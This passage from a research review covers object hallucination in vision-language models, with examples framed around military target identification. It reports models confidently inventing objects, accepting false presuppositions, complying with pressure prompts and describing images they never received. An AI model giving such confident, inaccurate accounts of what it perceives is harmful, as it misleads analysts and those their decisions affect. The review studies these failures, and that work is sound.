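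The encoder's precision (83.71%) and recall (98.33%) complicate this apparently strong evidence for override. If a positive means that the object is present, as is usual for POPE, these figures imply that in about 82% of the failures, LLaVA denied an object that was in the image. In the rest, where LLaVA reported an absent object, the encoder was right only about 15% of the time. An encoder that always answered "present" would have scored 82% on the same questions. The test therefore supports override for objects that LLaVA failed to report, but for invented objects, the encoder mostly made the same mistake as the full model.

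Ren and colleagues also compared the model's output probabilities with and without the image, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It averaged 1.20 for correct answers and 0.46 for hallucinated ones, so the image had changed the output less when the model hallucinated. In one example, a larger LLaVA model counted seven dwarfs around Snow White both with and without a picture that showed six. Both explanations predict this pattern, since a model that fails to detect the evidence can rely only on its expectation.

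In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided the task of filling in a missing caption word into four stages. One caption reads "Some women are playing __ on the beach." The text suggests volleyball, but in the image the women are playing soccer while some men play volleyball. The researchers asked models separate questions about the soccer, who was playing it, and the misleading alternative, volleyball. In the fourth stage, the models filled in the missing word.

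In every case in the table below, the model guessed wrongly from the text alone. After receiving the image, it kept that guess in some cases and corrected it in others. The ranges cover four small open models.

| Stage | Example question | Right answer | Accuracy when the model kept its guess | Accuracy when it corrected its guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Is soccer being played in the image? | Yes | 64–93% | 78–99% |
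| Relationship | Are the women playing soccer? | Yes | 74–89% | 89–98% |
| Misleading alternative | Are the women playing volleyball? | No | 16–30% | 53–61% |

When the models kept the wrong guess, they usually answered "yes" both when asked whether the women were playing soccer and when asked whether they were playing volleyball. Recognising the true object did not lead them to reject the expected one. Part of this may be a general tendency to answer "yes", because "no" is the right answer only to the misleading question. But that tendency would lower both columns, and the average gap between them was 33.7 points at this stage, compared with about 10 at each of the other stages.

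Fang and colleagues also looked at cases in which a model answered all the visual questions correctly, and asked how often it still wrote the wrong word. They scored the strength of the prior as

p = P(guess) / (P(guess) + P(true word))

where both probabilities come from the text alone. If a model gives "volleyball" a probability of 0.60 and "soccer" 0.006, p is 0.99. At or above that level, the models wrote the wrong word in 4% to 10% of these cases, compared with 2% to 7% below it. Override in its purest form, where a model gets every visual question right and then writes something else, was therefore uncommon in this test. A failure to rule out the expected alternative was much more common.

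### Weighing the image against the prior

Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, measured models' choice between image and expectation on a continuous scale. In one image, which the model completes a statement about, an eagle sits on a pirate's shoulder, where most people would expect a parrot. The main results come from 500 such conflicts. A conflict counted for a model only if that model gave the expected answer without an image, which left 391 to 425 conflicts for each of eleven open models.

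The token scores that softmax turns into probabilities are called logits. The main measure in the study, the margin, is the difference between two of them:

margin = logit(image-supported answer) − logit(expected answer)

If "eagle" has a logit of 12 and "parrot" 11, the margin is +1 and the model gives "eagle" about 2.7 times the probability of "parrot". If the logits are swapped, the margin is −1 and the model favours "parrot". For answers of several tokens, the margin uses only the first token. On clean images, the models favoured the image-supported answer in 64% to 82% of conflicts, depending on the model. This is far better than the counting results, but naming an eagle is easier than counting the legs of an animal the model already knows.

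To find out what moves the choice, Vankadaru and DuTell added blur or noise and fitted this equation:

logit P(image wins) = a · log τ − b · π + c

P is the probability that the model gives the image-supported answer, and "logit" means the log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)), which are zero when P is 50%. τ is the clarity of the image. For blur it equals 1 / (1 + σ²), where σ is the blur radius in pixels, and for noise it equals 1 / (1 + (σₙ/8)²), where σₙ is the noise level. A clean image has τ = 1, so log τ is zero for a clean image and negative for a degraded one. π is the strength of the prior, measured as the expected answer's lead when the model has no image, minus the average lead across all items. The weights a and b describe how strongly clarity and the prior affect the result, and c is the baseline for a clean image with an average prior. The fit also includes a term that distinguishes noise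 from blur.

For LLaVA-1.5, a was 0.31 and b was 0.22. Setting c to 1.0 matches the model's success rate on clean images. A blur of 8 pixels gives τ = 1/65 and log τ = −4.17, which lowers the log-odds by 1.29. A prior 2 logits stronger than average lowers them by another 0.44.

| | Average prior | Strong prior (π = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 73% | 64% |
| Blur of 8 pixels | 43% | 33% |

The percentages are the chance that the model's answer follows the image. Each cue affects that chance without needing the other. The researchers looked for an interaction, such as blur mattering only when the prior is strong, and found none in most of the fits. In the seven fits that applied the blur at the image size the model receives, the strongest blur lowered the chance by between 20 and 48 percentage points whether the prior was weak, medium or strong.

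That last condition matters in practice because some models shrink every image to a fixed size, such as 336 by 336 pixels, which removes most of a slight blur in a large photograph. When the researchers blurred the full-size image instead, the weight a fell almost to zero on three models. The sharpness of a picture on an analyst's screen is therefore a poor guide to the sharpness of the version the model processes.

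Both weights were clearly above zero on ten of the eleven models, while on Gemma 3 only the prior's weight was not. The two tendencies are real, but the equation is of little use for predicting a single answer. The two cues together explained only 3% to 10% of the variation between items. Given one conflict where the model's answer matched the image and one where it did not, the equation would rank them correctly 60% to 71% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

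The supplement reports a repeat of the behavioural part of the experiment on three commercial models, with about 300 conflicts for each. The percentages show how often each model gave the answer supported by the image.

| Model | Clean | Blur of 8 pixels | Strong noise | a (clarity) | b (prior) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.1% | 76.1% | 79.3% | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.0% | 84.2% | 87.9% | 0.18 | 0.07 |
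| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.1% | 90.8% | 92.4% | 0.18 | 0.11 |

These models followed the image more often than any open model did, but they still gave the expected answer in 5% to 10% of conflicts on clean images, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in nearly a quarter when the image was blurred. The effect of clarity is solid for all three, but the effect of the prior is clearly above zero only for GPT-6.1 Sol. The test of the prior was also weaker for these models, because their programming interfaces did not return usable scores and the researchers substituted the average prior of the open models. The researchers also dropped the replies that matched neither answer, about one in ten, so the percentages leave out some other kinds of error.

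### The object that contradicts the expectation

In the pirate picture, only the eagle conflicts with the prior. Vankadaru and DuTell used segmentation software to outline the contradicting object in each image, then edited it separately from the rest. Blurring only the object lowered the margin by 0.59 to 1.91 logits. Turning the object grey also lowered the margin, while turning an equal area elsewhere grey moved it by at most 0.13. Shrinking the object to half its size lowered the margin by 0.60 to 1.08 on the four models tested.

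The researchers predicted that sharpening an already clear object or raising its contrast would make models rely on the image over expectation more often, but the prediction failed on all nine models tested. Enlarging the object did not help either, and cropping the image to the object made eight of the nine rely on the image less often. Cropping corrected some answers in which expectation had overridden the image, but it turned a larger number of correct answers into wrong ones.

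The researchers took a heavily blurred image and restored the clean pixels of the object, about a tenth of the picture. The image-supported answer then won 10 to 35 percentage points more often. Restoring an equal area elsewhere changed little.

These results support both explanations. Models fail on degraded images partly because they get too little visual detail, and improving image quality in the right place restores many correct answers. The same improvement doesn't help when the image is already clear, so the remaining errors seem to come from expectation overriding what the image shows.

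The researchers then traced the evidence for the object through the network. They ran a model on the clean image and replaced its internal numbers, a few layers at a time, with those from a run on a grey copy. If the margin fell as it had for the grey image, the replaced numbers had carried the evidence. In the early layers, the evidence was at the positions that hold the image. At a point 53% to 74% of the way through the network, depending on the model, it moved to the position where the model writes its answer.

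Attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information from one position to another, perform much of the final step. Vankadaru and DuTell disabled the 20 heads that pushed hardest towards the image-supported answer. In ten models, this reversed 4% to 25% of the cases where the image had overridden the prior, while disabling random heads from the same layers reversed at most 6.5%. Disabling the selected heads had little effect on Gemma 3. Visual evidence followed much the same path through the model when the image agreed with the prior, so there seems to be no separate mechanism for conflicts that a developer could switch off.

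Some of this did not carry over to ordinary photographs. On yes/no questions about them, three LLaVA models lost 22 to 37 points of accuracy when the image contradicted the answer they gave without it. But editing the relevant object no longer had more effect than editing everything else in the image. Without an image, the models mostly gave a habitual "yes" or "no" that reflected little knowledge about the object.

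None of these experiments used drone, thermal or satellite images, so any conclusions about distant or blurred targets are inferences. A shovel seen from high altitude is small and often blurred, and both conditions lowered the margin in the tests. A model would therefore probably rely more on what usually appears in such a scene. It may report a rifle where rifles are common, or miss a real one where farm tools are common. A distant shovel may also be far smaller than the half-size objects in the experiment, and the same weights may not hold at that scale. The experiments also provide little evidence about rifles reported on an empty road, because such an image contains no contradicting object to restore.

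### Subtracting the expectation

Contrastive decoding is a remedy aimed directly at the language prior, and it needs no new training. The system calculates the scores for the next word twice, with and without the image, and then exaggerates the difference. In the version by Ren and colleagues, the new scores are

l_new = l_m + α(l_m − l_u)

where l_m are the logits with the image, l_u are the logits from the text alone, and α sets the strength of the correction. With α = 1, this simplifies to 2·l_m − l_u. Suppose the model is completing "The man is holding a", and the image shows a shovel.

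| Word | With image (l_m) | Text only (l_u) | New score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rifle | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 46% | 14% |
| shovel | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 38% | 71% |
| stick | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 15% | 14% |

Without the image, the model scored "rifle" above "shovel." The image lowered the score for "rifle," but not quite enough to put "shovel" ahead. Doubling the image's effect changed the answer to "shovel."

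The same arithmetic can turn a right answer into a wrong one, because it penalises an expected word whether or not it is correct. Suppose the man really is holding a rifle, but the image is poor. "Rifle" leads "shovel" by 0.8 with the image and by 2.5 from the text alone. The new lead is 2 × 0.8 − 2.5 = −0.9, so the system writes "shovel".

Ren and colleagues also propose a version that raises α when the outputs with and without the image are similar, since that similarity was more common in hallucinated answers. The adjustment is modest, as their formula and average divergences give an α of about 1.6 for hallucinated answers and 1.4 for correct ones. They report gains in POPE accuracy of up to 6.45 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 7.21 for Qwen-VL, both with 7 billion parameters.

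Critics of contrastive decoding argue that such gains are partly artefacts. If a model answers "no" too often on a yes/no test, anything that pushes it towards "yes" will raise its accuracy, even if it gets no better at telling present objects from absent ones. LLaVA-1.5 may well be such a case, since about four in five of its errors on the random version of POPE seem to have been denials of objects that were present. For weapon reports, a push towards "yes" would be a poor fix because it would also produce more false alarms. Accuracy alone cannot show whether a gain comes from such a push, so a developer would need to publish hit rates and false alarm rates with and without the correction.

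Vankadaru and DuTell found the same kind of trade-off when they corrected for the text-only answer in three LLaVA models by changing the models' internal values instead of their final scores. Accuracy rose by 3 to 14 points on photographs that contradicted the text-only answer, but fell by 3 to 12 points on those that agreed with it. Overall accuracy dropped slightly.

### Other attempts at correction

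Vankadaru and DuTell also tried to restore the image's influence by strengthening the attention heads that carry its evidence, which proved much harder than removing that influence. Tripling the heads' effect recovered between 12% of the overridden images (5 of 40, on InstructBLIP) and 33% (20 of 61, on Emu3), though these samples are small. On a second set of conflicts, strengthening the chosen heads worked better than strengthening random ones on only five of nine models, and it also made some correct answers wrong.

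Alzahrani and colleagues found a similar result with counting. In two models they examined, correct answers coincided with 20% to 35% more attention to the relevant parts. But when they increased attention to those parts, using the best setting they found for each model, accuracy rose by only 3.3 points. Warning the models that some images had been altered added 4.3 points, and letting four models reason before answering added 3.8. None of these changes came close to closing the 48-point gap between the models and people.

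The internal patterns that accompany hallucination can also carry useful information about the image, so in *From Suppression to Repair*, Zhao, Dong and colleagues (2026) try to correct these patterns rather than suppress them. They recorded a model's internal values for 5,000 images, each with one accurate and one hallucinated description, and looked for directions in which the two sets differed. While the model writes, their method shifts its internal values along those directions towards those typical of accurate descriptions, with a larger shift when the current values look more like those of a hallucinated description. On three older models, this lowered the share of captions with a hallucinated object by 14% to 47% in relative terms, and scores on a general test of visual ability rose by about 6%. The study did not include a recent commercial model, and outside users could not apply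 the method to one because it requires access to the model's internals.

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do better on counterfactual images when crops, enlarged panels, boxes or outlines point to the altered part. The prompts stated the usual fact before asking the question, which made the test harder. Without these visual cues, GPT-5 scored 78.3% on original images and 46.7% on altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70.7% and 46.6%. Crops and enlarged panels improved the results of both models, but had weak or negative effects on several open models. Zooming in on a suspected rifle is still sensible, since it may recover detail that the model lost when it shrank the image. But if the same model reports a rifle again, that is only weak confirmation, because the crop doesn't remove the model's expectation.

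## How the question and the scene suggest objects that are absent

A model's language prior affects its answers about any picture of a dog or a pirate, no matter who asks or how. The wording of a question and the other objects in the picture can add further expectations.

In the roadside scene with the three men, the shovel and the closed van, "Where is the rocket launcher?" is a presupposing question because it assumes a launcher is present. "Describe the five men in the image" overstates the number of men. The scene can also suggest an absent object, through what is called a co-occurrence effect. If the men wore helmets and stood behind sandbags, a model might report a weapon because these things usually accompany weapons, even if the user asked only what was in the image.

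Changing one input at a time separates these influences. In the formula p(y_t | v, x, y_<t), a presupposition or a false number changes only the question, x, so rewording the question while keeping the same image tests its effect. Companion objects change the image, v, so to test their effect, one can alter the image and keep the question. The language prior is in the model's parameters, which stay the same in both tests.

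A co-occurrence effect still depends on something the model learned, namely which objects go together. *The Curse of Multi-Modalities* (2024) separates objects that are frequent overall, which a model may report anywhere, from objects that are frequent in certain company, such as a phone that the model reports because it has recognised a person. Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, measure such company with pointwise mutual information:

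PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

P(a) is the share of images that contain object a, and P(a, b) is the share that contain both a and b. If helmets and rifles each appear in 10% of the images in a collection, they would appear together in 1% by chance. If they appear together in 5%, their PMI is log 5, or about 1.6. A common object that appears no more often with helmets than without them has a PMI of zero with helmets.

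### Questions that take the object for granted

Khayatan and colleagues built a benchmark called HalluScope to find out whether errors come from poor vision, from co-occurrence or from the question. It has four questions for each photograph. For a baseball game, the first is about a bat, which is there, and the second is about a statue, which is neither there nor likely to be. The third is about a baseball cap, the absent object with the highest total pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the objects in the picture. The fourth is "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?"

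A model that finds the bat and correctly says there is no statue can presumably see well enough. The researchers therefore attribute additional errors about the cap to co-occurrence, and further errors about the cap's logo to the wording of the question.

| Model | Finds the present object | Denies the unlikely object | Denies the plausible object | Rejects the presupposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
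| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.9% | 89.2% | 58.5% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 93.3% | 96.6% | 85.3% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.1% | 95.2% | 80.7% | 64.4% |

LLaVA-1.5 accepted the false presupposition 94% of the time, although it answered more than half of the direct questions by saying that the same kind of object was absent. Newer models do better. Qwen3-VL rejected 81.6% of the presuppositions, though the researchers left it out of their main evaluation because of its much heavier training.

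Attributing the result in the last column to the prompt is convincing, because the image and the absent object stay the same. Some of the effect still comes from the answer format, since the direct questions require a yes or no, while the presupposing question requires the model to correct the premise without being asked to. Attributing errors to co-occurrence is less convincing, because a plausible absent object may resemble something in the image, as a cap resembles a batting helmet. Correctly answering that there is no statue does not test whether the model can tell a cap from a helmet. The answer key also relied on Qwen2-VL to settle doubtful cases, which probably inflates that model's own score.

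Khayatan and colleagues then trained the models on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the accurate answer relative to the hallucinated one. When training gave more weight to pairs with a clear contrast, LLaVA-1.5's rejection rate rose to 84.7%, but its recognition of present objects fell from 94.9% to 84.3%.

A separate test with 750 true and 750 false presuppositions shows the trade-off more clearly. Before the training, Qwen2-VL accepted 88% of the true ones and 81% of the false ones. Afterwards it accepted 70% and 25%. Its signal detection sensitivity rose from about 0.3 to 1.2, and its criterion moved from −1.0 to +0.1. So the model became better at telling the two apart, as well as more inclined to say "no". It wrongly denied that an object was present in 30% of the questions about objects that were really there, up from 12%.

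### Requests that overstate a number

In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) studied how three open models with about 7 billion parameters each respond to prompts that overstate the number of objects in an image. They first asked "How many [objects] are there in the image?" and kept only the images whose objects the model counted correctly. Then they asked the model to describe one to five more objects than the image contained, for example four waterlilies in a picture of three. They scored the first number in the reply that the model did not negate. A prompt-induced hallucination is a reply that describes the false number of objects without correcting it.

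With two to four objects in the picture, the models usually gave the true number, but they followed the prompt in roughly 20% to 40% of cases, mostly when the prompt's number was off by one. Above four objects, they followed the prompt in up to 80% to 90% of cases, and the size of the exaggeration made little difference. For example, they described 59 cats in a picture of nine, although LLaVA-OneVision followed such extreme numbers less often than the other two models.

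The request to describe four waterlilies specified "in the image", and the models supplied details, which weakens the objection that they were only obeying an instruction. Qwen2-VL described 52 wine glasses, filled with red wine and standing in 13 rows and 4 columns, where there were apparently two.

Rudman and colleagues attribute the threshold to the models' confidence. When asked for a plain count, the models gave the true number a high probability for up to four objects. From five upwards, the true number was still the most likely answer, but its probability fell and that of neighbouring numbers rose. Confidence in the count correlated with behaviour under the false prompt at 0.46 in Janus-Pro and 0.37 in Qwen2-VL, but only 0.1 in LLaVA-OneVision, so it cannot be the whole explanation. It does fit the earlier results on blurred images, where models also gave the expected answer more often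 when the visual evidence was weaker. A correct count therefore does not show that a model is confident in the number.

To find where the false number enters, the researchers disabled attention heads by replacing a head's output at every position with its average, which removes anything specific to one word or image patch. They ranked the heads by how often disabling each one changed the reply from the false number to the true one. Then they disabled the top three together in Qwen2-VL and the top ten in the other two models.

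| | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the false number, before | 42.6% | 56.5% | 64.1% |
| Same, with random heads disabled | 37.8% | 54.6% | 58.3% |
| Same, with the selected heads disabled | 1.4% | 3.2% | 10.2% |
| Gives the true number, before | 45.7% | 37.7% | 30.5% |
| Same, with the selected heads disabled | 77.8% | 70.7% | 70.9% |

Accuracy on the plain counting question barely changed in two models and rose by about four points in LLaVA-OneVision. POPE scores stayed level or rose by a point. Disabling the same heads also made the models agree less often when the request named a false colour, such as a purple banana. Agreement fell from 99% to 5% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 80% to 20% in Qwen2-VL and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro.

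Many of the heads are in the first layer of the language model. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL have different vision encoders but the same underlying language model, and they share the two most influential heads and half of the top ten. This is good evidence that the copying comes from the language model. How the heads do it is still unclear, because their attention showed no distinct peak on the number the model wrote.

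This remedy has limits. Disabling ten heads in Qwen2-VL instead of three cut the success rate from 67% to 3%, so the choice of heads has to fit each model. A user of a commercial model has no access to its heads. The experiment also did not test objects that were wholly absent, since every picture contained some of the things in question.

### Pressure to produce an answer

The wording of a question can also push a model to hallucinate without naming a false fact. *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) presents Ghost-100, a set of 800 synthetic images in eight categories of 100. Each image is designed so that the target is absent or unreadable. Some images show a badge with a blurred or blank name, or a clock that gives no valid time. Others show a scene that lacks an expected object, such as a speaker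 at a podium without a microphone.

Each image comes with five levels of wording. For a badge, the mildest is "Is the name clearly visible in this image? Answer Yes or No." The second asks the model to try to transcribe the name, and the fifth begins "You will immediately provide the name on the badge" and forbids refusal.

The researchers used fixed rules to measure the rate of fabrication. GPT-4o-mini rated the intensity of each reply from 1 to 5 without seeing the image. A score of 1 is a refusal, 3 is a hedged guess, 4 is a confident false claim, and 5 is a claim with invented details, such as "three red candles on the cake".

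Between the mildest and the strongest wording, the fabrication rate rose from 23% to 42% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 21% to 38% in Qwen3-VL-8B and from 39% to 64% in DeepSeek-VL-7B. The average intensity also rose, from 2.39 to 2.85 in Qwen2.5-VL and from 2.01 to 2.73 in Qwen3-VL. Gemma-4-E4B, however, fabricated in 1.5% of cases at the first level, 13.5% at the third and almost none at the fifth, so stronger wording does not always cause more fabrication.

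The rise in average intensity may reflect only more frequent fabrication, because the average includes refusals. If every refusal scored 1 and every fabrication scored 4, the higher fabrication rate alone would raise Qwen2.5-VL's average by about 0.56, more than the 0.46 observed. The two measures are also inconsistent for InternVL2.5-8B. Its fabrication rate never fell below 14%, but its lowest average score, 1.01, allows at most one fabricated reply in 200. The paper's overall averages for some models do not match its figures for the separate levels, so the changes between levels are safer to use than the ranking.

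Jiang and colleagues say that only tone varies, but the task changes too. From the second level on, the badge and clock prompts are worded as if there were something legible. The strongest object prompt changes the decision rule: "If you are not 100% certain the image has no microphone, mark PRESENT". A "present" answer under that rule may reflect obedience more than false perception. Of the 100 images in which a person's actions imply the missing object, 22 failed an automatic check of the design rules, but the main results include them.

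The third level is more worrying for target identification. The prompt tells the model to scan for a microphone, "including small, blurred, occluded, or partially visible instances", and to decide on visual evidence. A commander looking for weapons might reasonably give the same instruction. In one example, a model that had twice reported no microphone now reported one, saying it was probably built into the podium. In another, a model read an unreadable clock as 10:10 and added that watch advertisements often use that time. The pressure made the model answer, and the time it gave seems to have come from its language prior.

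### Scenes with the usual companion missing

Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, name co-occurrence as a cause of hallucination, alongside the model's uncertainty about a word and the word's position late in a description. A direct test is to erase an object from a photograph and leave the objects around it in place. Moon, Nam and colleagues (2024), in *BEAF*, did this to 500 COCO photographs, producing 1,727 edited versions, and asked the same question about each original and its edits. If an apple is removed, the answer to "Is there an apple?" should change from yes to no. A model that says "no" both times would be right about the edited picture even if it had not detected the change, so both answers must be checked. *AutoHallusion* (2024) gives an example in which the bar stools are erased from a kitchen.

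Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, instead removed objects inside the model by deleting the image patches that covered the target, then asked whether the target was there. On COCO images, three open models answered "yes" 35% to 40% of the time when the picture contained something that usually appears with the target, and 15% to 16% of the time when it did not. On a completely black image, they answered "yes" 0% to 5.5% of the time. Images with missing patches are unlike anything in training, which probably raises all of these rates but does not obviously explain the difference between them.

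Hosseini and colleagues also used intact photographs that had never contained the target. For each target, GPT-4 proposed likely companions, such as a feeder for a bird, and a detector sorted the photographs by whether the companion was present. Five models answered neutral yes/no questions. With the companion in the picture, false alarm rates ranged from 6.8% for Qwen3.5-9B to 21.8% for LLaVA-1.6, compared with 0.3% to 3.8% without it. The researchers report the companion with the largest effect for each target, so these rates are closer to worst cases than averages.

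A model can also miss a real object when its usual companion is absent. GPT-4o-mini recognised 88.0% of the objects that were present when the companion was there too, and 67.6% when it was not. A model might therefore report a nonexistent rifle beside sandbags and miss a real one in a kitchen.

Co-occurrence bias comes from the vision encoder as well as the language model. Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the output of a vision encoder, without a language model, and recognition still fell when an object's usual surroundings were missing. Disabling the attention heads that copy a number from the prompt would not affect this bias.

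### One image, three questions

Suppose a user asks Qwen2.5-VL different questions about the three men beside the van. There is no launcher in the picture. The table applies the nearest measurements to these questions. For the count, those measurements come from the similar models in the experiment by Rudman and colleagues.

| Question | What it suggests | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| "Is there a rocket launcher in the image?" | Nothing beyond the name of the object | False "yes" in about 5% of cases if the scene makes a launcher unlikely, 19% if it makes one plausible |
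| "Where is the rocket launcher?" | A launcher is present | A position for the absent launcher in about 36% of cases, if the scene makes one plausible |
| "Describe the five men in the image" | Two extra men | Usually a correction to three; "four men" would be riskier |

In 1,000 pictures of plausible scenes with no launcher, the neutral question would produce about 193 false reports, and the question that presupposes a launcher would produce about 356. The count is less dangerous here only because there are few men. If eight men stood by the van and the user asked for a description of the ten, the models in the counting experiment would probably describe ten.

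These are extrapolations from everyday photographs, and the models are small and no longer new, but the pattern still matters for how people would use such a system. An officer who has just heard a radio report of a launcher is likely to ask where it is. The reply "behind the van" would then seem to confirm the report, although the system took the launcher from the officer's own question.

### Does neutral wording solve the problem?

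Operators could avoid leading questions, or software could rewrite them before the model receives them. Either would take little effort, and the figures above suggest that it would prevent many errors. But it would not have prevented the false alarms in Hosseini and colleagues' photographs or the wrong leg counts described earlier, which came from neutral questions.

The best recent test is *MissingBench-Verified* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026). It has 452 pairs of images, each made up of a real photograph of an ordinary object and an edited copy with one essential part removed, such as a bicycle's handlebar or a kettle's spout. In October 2026, the team asked nine models released that year whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible.

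The models answered 94% to 99.8% of the originals correctly, but on the edited images they gave the right answer, "not visible", only 40% to 70% of the time. Three people answered the edited images correctly 98% of the time, but this human score is an upper bound because the same people's answers decided which images needed re-editing. In 73 of the images, all nine models failed to recognize that the object was absent.

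Even this question names the part, which might suggest it. Luo and colleagues therefore asked five of the models to list every part they could see in each of a slightly larger set of images.

| Model | Correctly answers "not visible" | Lists the removed part anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70.1% | 19.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 54.2% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.9% | 36.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 45.1% | 42.7% |
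| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 39.6% | 49.4% |

The models invented the part less often when the question did not name it, but they also left out 10% to 14% of the parts that were there. After a correction for these omissions, the results differed from those of the direct question by at most 7.7 points and the models ranked in the same order, so removing the name from the question had changed little. The rates should not be applied to weapons, though, because a bicycle implies a handlebar much more strongly than a soldier implies a rifle.

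Telling the model that the part was missing helped only partly. The researchers added a simulated report from an object detector, which correctly stated that the detector had not found the part. When the model received the report after its first answer, accuracy rose by 6 to 30 points, but 44% to 85% of the original errors remained. A real detector might not have supplied that report, since OWLv2, which searches for any object the user names, reported the missing part in 74% of the edited images.

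Warning a model about misleading context can increase hallucinations. When Hosseini and colleagues told three open models to focus on key details and ignore misleading backgrounds, the models more often reported an absent object if its usual companion was in the scene. In LLaVA-1.6, the rate of these false alarms rose from 12.5% to 24.6%. Asking for a general description of the image before the question reduced the rate to 5.6%, but LLaVA-1.6 then recognised only 72.0% of the real objects that lacked their usual surroundings, down from 85.2%.

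Text inside an image can also bias a model toward reporting absent objects, even when the question is worded neutrally. In *Cure or Poison?*, Wang, Wang and Cai (2025) printed the question on a white strip below the image while also asking it in the prompt. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the adversarial version of POPE fell from 84% to 64%, and its share of "yes" answers rose from 62% to 82%. A blank strip had no effect, and Qwen2.5-VL improved slightly with the printed question. Military imagery often carries printed coordinates and labels, so developers would need to test models on frames that include such text.

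## Why fabricated reports sound certain, and whether they can be detected

The models that named a logo on a missing cap or counted four legs on a five-legged dog worded those answers as confidently as their correct ones, so a reader who sees only the text has little basis for telling which answers are wrong.

### What "confident" can mean

An answer may sound confident because its style is fluent and free of hedges, as in "One man is holding a rifle". A model may also state a confidence if asked, such as "90% sure", but it produces this number the same way it produces the rest of the text. The model also assigns a probability to each token, such as 0.45 for "rifle" in the earlier example, but a reader normally never sees it.

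Calibration is the match between such numbers and the truth. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number of answers. A score of zero is perfect, but it can hide a serious problem. In an invented example, a model checks 1,000 images for weapons and always states 90% confidence.

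| Images | Number | Stated confidence | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a weapon | 800 | 90% | 776 | 97% |
| Without a weapon | 200 | 90% | 124 | 62% |
| All | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 90% |

All the answers fall in one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so the ECE is zero. Yet the model reports a weapon in 38% of the target-free images, each time with 90% confidence. In the earlier crowd of 1,000 people, 50 of them armed, its accuracy would drop to about 64% while its stated confidence stayed at 90%.

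Something similar happens with real models. In *VL-Calibration*, Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) asked the small open model Qwen3-VL-4B to state its confidence on thirteen benchmarks. On A-OKVQA, a set of common-sense questions about photographs, it was right 83.6% of the time and had an ECE of 0.022, but its AUROC was 0.584. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and guessing gives 0.5. The stated confidence was about right on average but almost useless for picking out the wrong answers. Over all thirteen benchmarks, most of them harder reasoning tests, the ECE was 0.421 and the stated confidence was far too high.

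### Descriptions of images that were never there

Confident wording has the least support when a model describes an image it never received. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models 200 questions about images, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", without attaching any images. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they answered with confident visual details more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro gave the license plate as BYR 3342, from Texas, and the size of a nonexistent crowd as exactly ninety-eight people.

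GPT-5 also scored all the answers, including its own. It counted an answer as a mirage if the answer neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed uncertainty, so the rate may include some answers that describe nothing visual. The rate also depended on the prompt. When given a standard instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. Models reported the missing image more often in consumer chat applications than through the programming interfaces, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" largely removed that difference. Military software might well add such a line automatically.

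Asadi and colleagues distinguish a mirage, in which the model describes an image it never received, from an ordinary hallucination, in which it adds something false to its description of a real image. A mirage can still give a correct answer, since a model that calls an unseen chest X-ray normal will often be right. If a file gets lost between two programs, an analyst may be looking at the right photograph on screen without knowing that the model never received it.

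Invented content can also be biased. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, without supplying any images, its answers were heavily biased towards disease, including heart attacks and melanoma. They did not test military prompts, but a similar bias towards threats is conceivable and would be dangerous.

The same study tested four models on six benchmarks without the images, and they kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy. Part of that is lucky guessing, because most questions are multiple choice. On MMMU-Pro, a test of academic subjects, GPT-5.1 scored 76% with images and about 48% without them, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. Random guessing among four options would have kept 33%. The remainder must come from clues in the questions, general knowledge or test questions that leaked into the training data. A small text-only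 model, trained on a chest X-ray benchmark with the images removed, beat the leading VLMs and the average radiologist on held-out questions. A high score on a test of military images would likewise prove little unless the developer also published the score without images.

GPT-5.1's accuracy fell on three benchmarks when it was told that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without being told this in 23 subject categories and worse in five. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model "in mirage" uses hidden patterns in the questions that it does not use when told to guess. That is plausible, but the comparison covers one model, and the new instruction also asked for a written reason, which could have affected the answers.

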